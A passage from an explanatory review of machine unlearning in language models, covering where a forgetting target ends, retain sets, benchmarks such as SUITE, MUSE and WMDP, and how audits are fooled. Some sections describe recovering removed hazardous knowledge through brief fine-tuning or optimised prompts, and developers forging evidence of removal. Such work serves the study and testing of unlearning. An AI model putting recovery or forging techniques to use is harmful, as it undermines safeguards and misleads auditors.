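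Removing a fact can even make the target easier to infer. If the model knows that the company's chief executive is a man, the clues about the woman are much weaker evidence, so removing that fact strengthens the guess. This can't happen with strict deduction, where removing premises never adds a conclusion.

A model may also be able to infer a removed fact from general knowledge that nobody wants it to lose. Wei and colleagues give the example of inferring that Mount Fuji is a volcano from the beliefs that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Forgetting how craters form would affect answers about many other places. General knowledge may also be harder to remove, since *GONE* (2026) reports that commonsense relations were harder to remove from a Llama model than specific facts from Wikidata. The method that best removed the commonsense relations also damaged the model's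 answers to other questions about concepts.

### An exact answer in an artificial world

To measure how far a change should spread, researchers need to know how confident a model should be in each related fact. Hase and colleagues built a world in which they could calculate this. They took people, places and relationships from Wikidata and added their own links between properties, so that where someone studied, for example, affects their likely occupation. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences and trained a small, 83-million-parameter language model on them. The model learned more than 90% of the 100,000 facts.

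They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text by counting. It estimates how likely a person is to have attended each school from how often the text says so, and how likely each job is from the jobs of people who attended that school. It then combines the two:

p(job | person) = Σ p(job | school) · p(school | person)

where the sum runs over all schools. Suppose the text makes it 90% likely that Ben attended a school of architecture and 10% likely that he attended a law school. If 80% of the first school's students and 5% of the second's became architects, the probability that Ben is an architect is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725. If strong new evidence makes the law school 95% likely, the probability should drop to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.09.

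Hase and colleagues made 5,000 such changes to the language model by fine-tuning it, and compared the results with the Bayesian answers. The model always learned the new fact, but when the most likely answer to a related question should also have changed, it gave the new answer only 1% of the time. Its average error in the probability of the related fact rose from 0.34 to 0.59. It also failed on much simpler consequences. For example, it could learn that someone attended a school without learning that this claim "is true".

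The experiment used one editing method and a very small model that hadn't properly learned words such as "not" and "or", so larger models may do better. It also replaced facts instead of removing them, and followed the effects forwards, from a person's school to their job, whereas deep unlearning usually works backwards from a target to the evidence for it. If Carla wanted a model to forget that Ben is an architect, the engineer would have to decide whether the model could still name his school, which lets anyone guess his job with 72.5% confidence.

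The same counting method could provide a standard for removal. Deleting the sentences about Ben's school and recalculating would show exactly how sure the model should still be about his job. This works because the researchers chose the links and could count every sentence. Nobody has a list of the links for a real model, and experts may disagree about how strong they are.

### What would settle the dispute

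Advocates of wider removal argue that a removed fact can be recovered from related facts left in the model. A decisive experiment would have a capable investigator question the unlearned model about everything except the target facts, using a second model to help with the reasoning, and count how many targets the investigator recovered. Another investigator would need to try without the unlearned model, because a fact such as Ben's parentage may be easy to find elsewhere. If leaving the supporting facts in the model didn't raise the number of recovered targets, there would be little reason to remove them. Wei and colleagues' use of a judge is the closest existing test, but they didn't compare the judge with someone who lacked the model, or test whether removing selected supporting facts would prevent the judge from recovering the targets.

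The critics would want a full account of the damage, including the loss of the supporting facts themselves. If the procedure stopped the investigator and removed only facts that people rarely use, it would answer most of their practical objection. It wouldn't persuade someone who defines unlearning by retraining. They would check whether a model retrained without the requested documents can still name Ben's mother. If it can, they would consider removing that fact an error, however much it helps Carla.

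## Where the target ends and what must be kept

People who ask a model to forget something rarely say what it should keep. Carla has no reason to mention the town where Ben lives, other families or the meaning of "grandmother", but a careless procedure can damage the model's knowledge of any of them. An engineer has to decide where the target ends, even when the request names it clearly.

### A name is not a boundary

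In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich published Who's Harry Potter, a pioneering method for making a language model forget a famous subject. As Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, the engineer takes text about Harry Potter, replaces his name with a generic one such as Jon, and records which next words the original model predicts. The engineer then trains the model to make the same predictions from the unaltered text. The model learns to treat Harry Potter like an unknown person called Jon, so his name no longer prompts it to mention Hogwarts.

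"Forget Harry Potter" could refer to the character or the whole series, and what the model forgets depends on which names the engineer replaces. Replacing only Harry's name should spare much of what the model knows about Hogwarts, while replacing every invented name in the series should remove far more.

RWKU, a benchmark from 2024, tests how well models can be made to forget prominent people. According to *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), it tests the target knowledge with fill-in-the-blank sentences, questions and adversarial prompts. It also uses fill-in-the-blank sentences and questions to test neighbouring knowledge, so it can detect damage that a general exam would miss. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) objects that such benchmarks don't control how close their retain questions are to the target. Without that control, an average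 score over all the neighbouring knowledge can't show where the damage begins.

### Forgetting the historian but keeping the town

Wilhelm Wattenbach was a German historian born in Rantzau, in Holstein. A model trained on a document about him can also learn where Rantzau is, and gradient ascent on the whole document trains the model to forget both facts. Liu and colleagues proposed a narrower task, "targeted unlearning", in which the model forgets only the document's information about Wattenbach and keeps the rest.

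Their method extends the name changes. For the words "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in", the engineer substitutes another person, such as Alan Turing, and prompts the original model to use what it knows about Turing. If the prediction includes Turing's name, the engineer transfers that probability to Wattenbach's name, so that the text doesn't change subject halfway through. The engineer repeats this with 20 names and trains the new model to match the average:

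training target = (1/20) · Σ (original model's prediction with name i, changed back)

If the 20 people came from 20 different places and the model predicted each place with near certainty, every place would get a probability of about 5%, so the model would not strongly favor any of them. Rantzau's name never changes, so the fact that it is in Holstein should survive. Liu and colleagues justify the averaging by treating knowledge of Wattenbach as a common cause of a text and its continuation, so that averaging over many possible lives removes the influence of that knowledge.

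They tested the method on 100 lesser-known people, using 476 questions about them, 1,826 about other things linked from their Wikipedia pages, and 493 about unrelated famous people. The model responded to more than 90% of the questions about the targeted people by indicating that the information was unavailable. It also kept most of its other knowledge without any retain set, although its general usefulness declined somewhat. Gradient ascent often produced gibberish. Prompting the model not to discuss the targeted people made it refuse unrelated questions too.

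Liu and colleagues made the boundary easier to draw in two ways. They left out celebrities and former US presidents, because facts about them appear in many documents and involve many other people and things. They also wrote the questions about linked subjects so that none required knowledge of the target. "Where is Rantzau?" meets that condition, but "Which historian was born in Rantzau?" does not, because the historian is the target.

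### Scope as a class of equivalent texts

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, give a formal definition of the boundary. For a removal task T, they write x ∼ y when the texts x and y represent the same unit of knowledge. The scope of x is then its equivalence class:

[x] = {y : x ∼ y}

The changed model should assign near-zero probability to every text in the scope of the forget examples. Texts from a separate retain distribution should stay about as probable as before or become more probable.

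The definition covers failures that a list of examples misses. Liao and colleagues describe a model trained with NPO to forget hazardous biology. It produced nonsense when asked in English but revealed the same knowledge when asked in Spanish. In the experiments on lesser-known people, though, most methods also worked when the questions were in other languages.

Rewordings and translations of a fact can be treated fairly well as an equivalence class. Equivalence must be transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Relatedness between facts isn't transitive. "Ana is Carla's grandmother" is closely related to "Ben is Carla's father", which is related to "Ben is an architect", which is related to what architects do. If each link counted as equivalence, Carla's request would cover architecture.

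Even a careful measure of meaning can break the rule that equivalence is transitive. Suppose a judge scores how far apart two texts are and treats a difference of up to 10 points as equivalence. If A and B differ by 8 points, and B and C by another 8, then A and C could differ by 16. The judge would count A and C as different, although the definition requires them to be equivalent. Forcing the relation to be transitive would add C to the scope of A, and a long enough chain of such texts could add almost anything.

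A text also can't be partly in an equivalence class, so the definition can't represent beliefs that should only weaken, like the one about the number of male prime ministers in Hase's example. A class can't separate the parts of one text either. "Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, a town in Holstein" contains one fact to forget and one to keep, but Liao and colleagues assume that the forget and retain distributions share no knowledge. Their definition also sets no requirement for texts that are neither equivalent to a forget example nor part of the retain distribution.

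A defender could reply that scope was only ever meant to cover different expressions of the same fact, not related facts. That reply is consistent and puts the facts about Ben outside Carla's request, but someone still has to decide which expressions count as the same for a particular task. In the method that Liao and colleagues propose, advanced language models make much of this decision by writing a line of reasoning and a suitable response for each forget example. The engineer trains the target model on these and adds a loss based on gradient ascent. The paper reports better forgetting and retention than earlier methods on WMDP, and more resistance to attacks. This is evidence for training on reasoning, but it doesn't show that the knowledge divides into equivalence classes, because the model learns its boundary from the written examples.

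### Selecting part of an answer

Xu and colleagues draw the boundary inside the answer. Asked for the title of Stephen King's first published novel, a model may reply, "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*." Only "Carrie" reveals the fact, so they define the target as a "knowledge association", the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token at the point where the fact begins:

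K(z) = π(· | z)

Here z is the question plus the answer so far, and π gives the model's probabilities. This suits the Wattenbach case, because the model may keep the word "Rantzau" and facts about the town as long as "Rantzau" is no longer a likely continuation of a sentence about where Wattenbach was born.

Ideally, the unlearned model's probabilities would match those of a model retrained without the forget set. Since that retrained model isn't available, the KARU method uses reinforcement learning to reward or penalise what the model writes. On forget questions, each token that carries the fact gets a reward of −1 and each token of a refusal gets +1. On retain questions, the signs are reversed. A second term spreads probability over more tokens wherever the fact would appear, because models' predictions are similarly spread out for invented facts they never learned.

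Xu and colleagues also found that unlearning did more damage to retain examples whose internal representations were closer to those of the forget set. KARU therefore trains more often on the closest retain examples. The table shows average word-overlap scores for Llama3-8B-Instruct on RWKU. RULE is an earlier reinforcement-learning method that gives one reward to the whole answer. It uses the same training algorithm as KARU here.

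| Method | Target | Neighbouring knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 |
| RULE | 32.5 | 71.9 |
| KARU | 22.6 | 71.1 |

KARU removed more of the target, but selecting the right tokens didn't reduce the damage to neighbours. A general knowledge test would not have revealed this damage, since that score fell only from 63.3% to 63.0%. When Xu and colleagues added the parts of KARU one at a time, token rewards and the spreading of probability together lowered the neighbour score from 71.9 to 65.3. Training more often on close retain examples raised it back to 71.1. In this experiment, the choice of retain examples protected neighbours more than selecting the right tokens within the answer did.

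KARU finds the important tokens with named-entity recognition, software that marks the names of people, places and other things. This works for "Carrie" but would probably fail for a question such as "Was *Carrie* King's first published novel?", because the answer "Yes" contains no name. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that KARU needs more accurate ways to locate knowledge.

### Sixteen degrees of closeness

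Peleg and colleagues describe unlearning as asymmetric. The list of facts to forget is short, but forgetting has to hold for every way of asking about them. The knowledge to keep is everything else, which nobody can list. They argue that the retain set defines the effective forget set, since the model has no other information about where forgetting should stop.

The SUITE dataset has four topics: the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history, and the conservatorship that gave others legal control of Britney Spears's affairs. The Salem trials are fairly self-contained, while the *Challenger* disaster is part of a much larger history of spaceflight. For Jobs and Spears, an unlearning procedure must remove sensitive details but keep facts about their careers.

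Each topic has 25 facts, and each fact has three kinds of question. For the time at which the shuttle broke apart, they work like this:

- A direct question names the *Challenger* and asks how many seconds after liftoff it broke apart.
- A reversed question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- An indirect question asks how far into its flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred, so the model has to identify the event first.

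Every question has 15 variants, and different language models wrote the variants for training and testing. Indirect questions appear only in the test. A fact counts as forgotten only if a language model judges that no variant reveals it.

The questions about related knowledge fall into 16 tiers, numbered 0 to 15, except that Salem has no tier 0. For the *Challenger* disaster, tier 0 covers facts about the shuttle apart from the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Tier 1 covers the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, tier 4 the Apollo 13 mission, tier 10 the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and tier 15 the International Space Station. Training uses half the questions from tiers 0 to 10, and tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test.

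Two further controls check for superficial learning. One copies the form of a forget question but changes its subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. The other uses words from the topic in a different sense, such as how deep the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench, is. There are also general-knowledge questions.

### What a narrow retain set misses

To compare SUITE with earlier practice, Peleg and colleagues made a narrow version of it that imitates LKF, a benchmark of lesser-known historical facts. The narrow version has only direct questions in its forget set and only tiers 1 to 5 in its retain set. They used it to train Llama-3.2-3B to forget the *Challenger* disaster, then tested the model on all of SUITE. The table gives the percentage of retain questions answered correctly.

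| Method | General knowledge | Same sentence form | Shared words | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 | 36.0 | 47.6 |
| Gradient difference | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 | 13.6 | 18.8 |
| NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| PDU | 87 | 20 | 64 | 12 | 24.0 | 34.0 |
| RMU | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 | 37.6 | 44.8 |
| JensUn | 88 | 24 | 64 | 0 | 36.0 | 43.2 |
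| JensUn++ | 87 | 36 | 70 | 0 | 32.0 | 43.2 |

PDU treats unlearning as an optimisation problem with constraints. JensUn trains the model to give a short refusal on the forget set and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' improved version, trains the model to give a complete, polite refusal.

Accuracy on general knowledge stayed near 86% for every method except gradient difference, but accuracy on tier 0 fell from 44% to between 0% and 16%. Tier 0 has only 25 test questions. The original model answered 11 of them correctly, and four of the unlearned models answered none correctly. The difference between 12% and 16% is therefore a single question, but the overall drop is too large to dismiss.

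The narrow test would have hidden much of this, because its retain questions are reworded versions of those used in training. After NPO, the model's score on those questions rose from 27.7% to 76.5%, but its score on new questions from the same five tiers fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. The retain loss had taught the model a particular set of answers without protecting related knowledge.

Testing with direct questions alone also made forgetting look much more complete than it was. After NPO, direct questions recovered 16% of the facts, while reversed questions recovered 92%. After RMU, direct questions recovered only 4%, but adding indirect questions raised this to 80%, and reversed questions recovered every fact.

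After RMU, the model produced gibberish for all ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", including one about the letters in the word. When Peleg and colleagues wrote "challenger" in lowercase, the answers became readable, though often wrong. The model seems to have learned to react to one token, so questions that leave out the shuttle's name can avoid the disruption.

### What changed with better examples

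Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on SUITE's full training set. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the narrow set and the second is for SUITE. A fact counts as recovered if any direct, indirect or reversed question reveals it.

| Method | Facts recovered, % | Average retained accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 51.1 |
| Gradient difference | 16 → 4 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
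| NPO | 96 → 12 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 → 36 | 39.5 → 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 → 100 | 46.9 → 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 → 0 | 47.1 → 50.5 |

Better examples helped only methods that could learn the distinctions in them. With these examples, every method except RMU removed more of the target facts, and every method except NPO preserved more of the facts that should be kept. RMU still failed completely on the worst-case measure, although indirect questions revealed somewhat less than before.

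Peleg and colleagues conclude that training data matters at least as much as the algorithm. Their results support this, with some qualifications. SUITE's training set includes reversed questions, so a large improvement on those is expected. Indirect questions are a fairer test because neither training set contains them. With NPO, asking indirect questions as well as direct ones raised the share of facts recovered by 12 percentage points after training on the narrow set, but by only 4 after training on SUITE. Gradient difference also used a learning rate ten times higher on the narrow set than on SUITE, so gentler training may explain part of its better retention with SUITE.

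It isn't clear which of SUITE's additions helped most. With JensUn++, leaving out the questions that copied the form of forget questions lowered average retention from 50.5% to 48.5%. Leaving out the questions with shared words lowered it by one point, but accuracy on the shared-word test rose from 62% to 68%. Peleg and colleagues suggest that tier 0 already contains enough harmless uses of "Challenger".

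Their experiments also match each retain example with a forget example in the same format, so that the model can't use the format to tell them apart. Without this pairing, the share of facts recovered rose from 4% to 40% for gradient difference and from 12% to 28% for NPO. Both methods also retained slightly more without it, so pairing mostly helped with forgetting.

Tier 0 remained the hardest to protect. After training on SUITE to forget the *Challenger* disaster, the JensUn++ model scored 36% on tier 0, compared with 44% originally and 0% after training on the narrow set. When the same model was trained to forget all four topics in turn, questioning recovered only 3% of the facts it was meant to forget, and its average accuracy on tier 0 fell from 44.0% to 38.7%. The other methods left tier 0 accuracy between 17.3% and 30.7%. Even the JensUn++ model refused to name the material covering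 the shuttle's nose, which it was supposed to remember.

### Who draws the tiers

Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated the semantic tiers, and the researchers checked them by hand. The order is open to dispute, and a historian, an engineer and a relative of one of the astronauts might each produce a different one. For the *Challenger* topic, the Chernobyl nuclear disaster is in tier 3, closer than Apollo 13, but the Three Mile Island nuclear accident is in tier 13. The 1986 appearance of Halley's Comet is ranked closer than the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope. Events from the same year as the *Challenger* disaster seem to have counted as close, along with other accidents and space missions.

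Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that they measured closeness with a different language model from those they tested, and suggest that a developer could use the model it wants to change. That might predict damage better, since the RWKU experiments linked damage to internal representations. But predicting which facts are at risk doesn't settle which ones should be kept, because a model could represent two facts as close neighbours even when a court would require one to be removed and the other kept.

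The line between tier 0 and the target matters more than the order of the other tiers, and drawing it depends on values as well as meaning. Steve Jobs's career and his illness fall on opposite sides, but a question about why Tim Cook took over at Apple in 2011 involves both. Spears might want a model to forget her conservatorship, while a journalist or someone under a similar order might want it to keep the public court history. European law already requires such interests to be weighed when a person asks a search engine to remove a link. Peleg and colleagues warn that companies could also use unlearning to delete information that is merely inconvenient to them. A company that defines its own tiers could do this and still get an excellent score.

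### Knowledge that nobody named

A retain set is finite, however carefully someone draws the tiers. SUITE's training set has at most 450 retain questions for each topic, and a language model contains far more knowledge than they cover. A critic could fairly say that the procedure protects only a sample of that knowledge and doesn't ensure that the model keeps the rest.

Protection can generalise to questions left out of training. Training included no questions from tiers 11 to 15, which cover more distant subjects such as the Hubble Space Telescope. Yet after unlearning the *Challenger* disaster with JensUn++, the model scored 65.6% on those tiers, compared with 64.8% originally. Across all four topics, its score on them fell only from 57.2% to 54.6%.

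But those tiers are the furthest from the target, where damage is usually smallest. Leaving out something close is a harder test, and the narrow training set did this by omitting tier 0. Even JensUn++, which kept its full score on the questions with shared words, lost every correct answer about the shuttle itself. A finite retain set may therefore protect much distant knowledge but fail to protect a close neighbour that nobody thought to include.

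The way a method uses its retain examples also affects how well they protect other facts. Gradient difference, NPO and PDU train on the correct answers to retain questions, while RMU, JensUn and JensUn++ are designed to preserve the original model's behaviour. After training on the narrow set, the first three scored between 13.6% and 24.0% on new questions from tiers 1 to 5, and the other three between 32.0% and 37.6%. Preserving behaviour seems to protect more unnamed facts, though it didn't protect those in tier 0.

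The name-changing method doesn't need a list of what to keep. For the request about Wattenbach, the engineer chooses which names to replace and leaves the rest of the text alone, so nobody has to remember to put Rantzau in a retain set. This is an advantage when the target is a little-known person with a distinctive name. The method is harder to apply to a request to forget how to make a toxin, because the steps involve ordinary chemicals and equipment, and replacing their names would also change what the model learns about them.

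## How side effects are audited

A developer who has removed a fact still has to find out what else changed. Auditors find some damage because they think to test for it. After Carla's request, for example, an auditor might check that the model can still say where Ben lives. But if nobody thinks to ask about Ben's job, the model could lose that fact and still pass. The auditor needs a way to produce questions that doesn't depend on guessing where the damage is.

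Some of the changes an audit finds may be wanted. Suppose the model can no longer name Ben's mother. Advocates of wider removal would count that as success, but under the retraining definition it is damage if the remaining documents name her. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a 2025 survey of unlearning verification, distinguishes the data owner who asks for removal, the provider who carries it out and the auditor who checks it. These three may well disagree about whether the loss is damage. The auditor can classify it only if someone wrote down before the test which related answers should change.

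### From texts to single facts

*From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) derives audit questions systematically from the training text. Its system, LUCID, first turns the forget text and the retain text into two knowledge graphs. Each link in a graph is one fact, consisting of two things and the relation between them, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). A program works out whom each pronoun refers to, and a language model trained for the task extracts the facts.

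LUCID then removes shared facts from the forget graph:

facts to test = facts in the forget text − facts that also appear in the retain text

If both texts give 1472 as the year Orkney became part of Scotland, a model that still gives that date hasn't failed to forget. Finally, the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes questions about each remaining fact, using the passage it came from. Each question must have a single answer that the passage alone supplies.

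Jiang and colleagues applied this to the two collections in the MUSE benchmark. The news articles to be forgotten yielded 24,763 facts, and removing the shared ones left 16,912. The Harry Potter books yielded 41,123 facts, and the same step left 27,254. With about four questions per remaining fact, the audits had 69,609 questions for the news articles and 111,855 for the books.

### What a hundred questions missed

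MUSE tests knowledge with 100 questions. Jiang and colleagues counted a fact as covered if the two things it links matched those in a MUSE question, even if the question was about a different relation. By this generous count, the questions covered 0.8% of the news facts and 7.1% of the book facts. Of the 2,922 covered book facts, however, 2,449 were also in the retain text, so the model should have kept them. Without the facts shared with the retain text, coverage of the book facts fell to 1.7%.

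LUCID found more than a hundred times as many leftover answers as MUSE, but it used hundreds of times as many questions. The change from before unlearning to after is therefore more informative than the raw counts. The table counts answers that contained every word of the reference answer. Both methods used a retain term that penalises departures from the original model's predictions.

| Text and method | MUSE's questions | LUCID's questions |
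|---|---|---|
| News, gradient ascent | 33 → 18 (−45%) | 4,688 → 3,702 (−21%) |
| News, NPO | 33 → 19 (−42%) | 4,688 → 3,780 (−19%) |
| Books, gradient ascent | 25 → 6 (−76%) | 4,729 → 3,490 (−26%) |
| Books, NPO | 25 → 4 (−84%) | 4,729 → 3,447 (−27%) |

On these figures, the short test made forgetting look two to three times as complete as the long one did.

Shared facts distort the result in the other direction. Leaving them in the news audit raised the word-overlap scores by 19.7% to 26.1%, depending on the method. A higher score means the model recalled more, so the shared facts made unlearning look worse, although Jiang and colleagues write that leaving them in overestimates how well unlearning works.

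LUCID's questions also have faults. In samples the researchers checked by hand, only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate. The removal step catches only exact matches, so it would leave "Ana is Carla's grandmother" in the audit even if the retain text called Carla Ana's granddaughter or contained both facts about Ben.

A bigger limitation is that LUCID tests only whether knowledge of the target remains. Jiang and colleagues leave testing of the retained facts to future work, though the extension seems straightforward. An auditor could write questions from every fact in the retain graph, ask the model before and after unlearning, and see which answers it can no longer give. The auditor could also use the graph to identify facts on a path to the target and record in advance whether unlearning should weaken them. This would find damage that nobody had listed,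 but only to facts in the retain text. Estimating damage from gradients has the same limitation.

### When the test defines the target

Most published audits rely on short, fixed lists of questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers.

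If a benchmark names a topic but doesn't specify the data to remove, its test questions end up defining the target, and a developer can succeed just by recognising those questions. Thaker and colleagues found that ECO, the method that disrupts prompts its classifier flags as sensitive, had done something like this on WMDP. The testing software introduces each question with its subject, and the harmless subjects usually had "college" in their names. The classifier had learned to rely on that word. Without the introduction, it was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

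TOFU does specify its data, but its questions are almost as easy to recognise. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that refuses to answer whenever a removed author's full name appears in the question or the answer. It correctly handled at least 99.7% of the forget questions and all of the retain questions, without any change to the underlying model.

Retain questions can also depend on the data being removed. Successful unlearning should then lower the retain score, which is scored as damage. RWKU is designed to reward low scores on questions about a famous person and high scores on questions about neighbouring knowledge, but it doesn't establish how much the neighbouring knowledge depends on facts about that person. None of its baseline methods did well on both. The methods may be weak, but Thaker and colleagues point out that doing well on both may be impossible.

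Small changes to the questions can reverse an audit's result. Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about a removed author and one about a retained author. For one pair, a retrained model named the retained author correctly and made up an answer about the removed one. A model trained to prefer refusals refused both questions, and ECO answered both, including the one it was supposed to block. Across many pairs, these two methods did much worse on the retained-author question than when it was asked alone. Gradient ascent had a lower score on the questions asked alone, and pairing them hardly changed it.

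One audit on WMDP replaced a wrong option in each harmless multiple-choice question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget set, and left the right answer in place. Accuracy in college biology fell by 2% for the original model and by 20% for the model after RMU. The standard questions would have shown little loss in biology.

Later benchmarks address some of these problems. SUITE grades its retain questions by closeness to the target and includes harmless questions that share words with it, which exposes keyword reactions like the one seen with "SARS-CoV-2". LUCID removes shared facts, but it still tests one fact at a time, so it would miss the failure on paired questions. Other researchers have extended the tests to more languages. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* reports that forgetting in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others and can reinforce harmful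 content in them.

Thaker and colleagues doubt that fixing benchmarks one flaw at a time will be enough. They call for a well-specified set of data to remove, question formats that developers haven't seen, and a clear statement of what an attacker can do. They also recommend methods with provable guarantees, but acknowledge that existing ones are largely impractical for language models.

### Tests that may supply the answer

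Some audits try to bring the removed knowledge back with a little further training or a specially optimised prompt. In one experiment, training an RMU model on just five retain-set examples raised its score on hazardous biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that such tests often can't show that the knowledge survived unlearning, because they may add information to the model.

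They demonstrated the problem with TOFU's invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on a few hundred multiple-choice questions about these authors. Its accuracy improved on other TOFU questions it had never seen. Facts about one invented person shouldn't reveal facts about another, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. A model could therefore seem to recover forgotten answers when it was only guessing.

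Feng and colleagues compare the information needed to answer the test questions with the information a prompt can carry. Choosing among four options takes 2 bits, so getting 55% of about 1,300 questions right takes roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A prompt of 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 32,000, can carry about 100 × 15 = 1,500 bits, so in principle it could contain all of those answers. But this is only an upper limit, and the researchers who built the prompt had optimised it on fewer than ten questions. It's hard to see how it could have picked up the answers to the rest. In a second, more persuasive experiment, an optimised prompt raised the score of an ordinary Llama model, which had not gone through unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8% on the same test. A higher score therefore doesn't have to mean that unlearning failed.

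The answer format also affects the result. With an optimised prompt, an unlearned model got 53.9% of the biology questions right when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. In another test, they searched for short additions to the prompt that would draw out the right answer. RMU made this harder in both formats. NPO made it harder when the answer was a letter, but easier than before unlearning when the model had to write the answer out.

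A test's format can mislead an audit of side effects. If a multiple-choice score falls, the model may have lost facts or become worse at choosing answer letters. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for every format and limiting how much information a test may add.

### Certifying without a reference model

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that retraining a large language model for every request is impractical, so auditors use substitutes for the reference model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) tests how much an auditor can certify without the reference model. It uses models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, for which the researchers could build the reference model and check the results against it.

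Each model learned eight invented facts, four to forget and four to keep. Its reference model went through the same training without the four facts to forget. Nine models with five random seeds each gave 45 cases. Several unlearning methods then produced 820 candidate models.

Yang and Yeung found that even closeness to the reference can be an unreliable measure if an auditor tests it only on wordings used in training. Candidates that did well by this measure still retained the supposedly forgotten facts when tested on new wordings. Their loss on those facts was 2.82 lower than if they had never learned them. For a one-token answer, that difference would make the right answer about 17 times as probable.

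Their alternative needs the base model, from before it learned any of the facts, and some extra invented facts that no model has seen. For each fact in a new wording, the auditor calculates

change = loss under the unlearned model − loss under the base model

If the target is gone, the changes for forgotten facts should look like the changes for never-learned facts. Clearly lower values for the forgotten facts mean some knowledge remains. General damage tends to raise the loss on both groups, so it is less likely to be mistaken for forgetting. In a final check with wordings the researchers had kept sealed, the test rejected the model that still knew everything in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44.

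Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Only 28% of the candidates that passed matched the never-learned level to within the normal variation between retraining runs. A dishonest developer could also pass the test. Yang and Yeung took models that knew the facts and lowered the score of each forbidden answer by a fixed amount. In 12 of the 45 cases, the altered model passed every test that relied on querying it. Yang and Yeung therefore claim only to assess methods that developers apply honestly.

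Fixed limits on side effects worked badly. One limit required the loss on the four kept facts to stay below 0.5. The original models, which had lost nothing, failed it in 41 of 45 cases because they had never learned the facts that well. The reference met all the fixed limits in only one case. When Yang and Yeung set the limits from the reference's own performance, 38 candidates in 15 cases qualified, and the procedure returned "uncertified" for the other 30 cases. Allowing that answer is sensible, but an auditor without a reference can't set those limits.

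The test can't work for some facts. A model retrained without a tenth of TOFU's fictional authors can still predict their answers fairly well from the style of the others. Its loss on those answers is between 0.5 and 2, compared with about 8 for questions that are new to it. The test required a loss of about 8, so it rejected every candidate.

Yang and Yeung prove a general version of this under strong assumptions. If two situations look identical to the auditor, but the retained data reveals the fact in only one of them, no rule can choose correctly in both. In controlled tests, they could tell such situations apart quite well by giving the base model the supporting evidence in its prompt. This method requires having that evidence.

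### What the final parameters can't prove

Suppose the blogger doesn't trust the developer, so the developer hands over the model's parameters as proof that the blog post is gone. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) explains why this isn't enough. Each training step depends on a small batch of examples only through their average gradient.

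Suppose that, for a single parameter, the blog post has a gradient of 4 and the other document in its batch has a gradient of 2, so the average is 3. Two different documents with gradients of 5 and 1 also average 3, so they would have moved the parameter by the same amount. A match is harder to find with many parameters, but a developer can try many batches and keep the closest. If this works for every step that used the post, training without the post could have produced the same model, to within a small error at each step. The parameters are then consistent with training either with or without the post. Thudi and colleagues call this substitution "forging".

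A complete training log doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who reruns the steps has to tolerate small numerical differences between computers. The developer can therefore take the real log and replace the batches that contained the post, while leaving every intermediate model unchanged. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure, by showing that a particular algorithm ran. They suggest using verifiable computation, which can prove that a prescribed calculation took place on specified data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) takes up this idea and warns that a dishonest developer may still select the batches strategically.

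Forging undermines proof that data was removed, but honest retraining remains just as effective. Someone who cares only about outputs can test them directly, though outputs are a poor guide to what happened inside the model. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) fooled output-based checks on image classifiers about 97% of the time without changing the model's internal representations. They propose comparing internal changes on the removed data with those on matched retained data, to tell a targeted change from general drift.

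### How many questions are enough

Even well-chosen questions can be too few. Suppose an auditor asks 25 questions about facts close to the target, and accuracy falls from 44% to 36%, or from 11 correct answers to 9. If the auditor treats the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 25 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 25) ≈ 0.138

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, or about 27 points, either way. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 35 points to a rise of 19. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 8 points at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need

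n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.44 × 0.56 + 0.36 × 0.64) / 0.08² ≈ 580

questions in each run.

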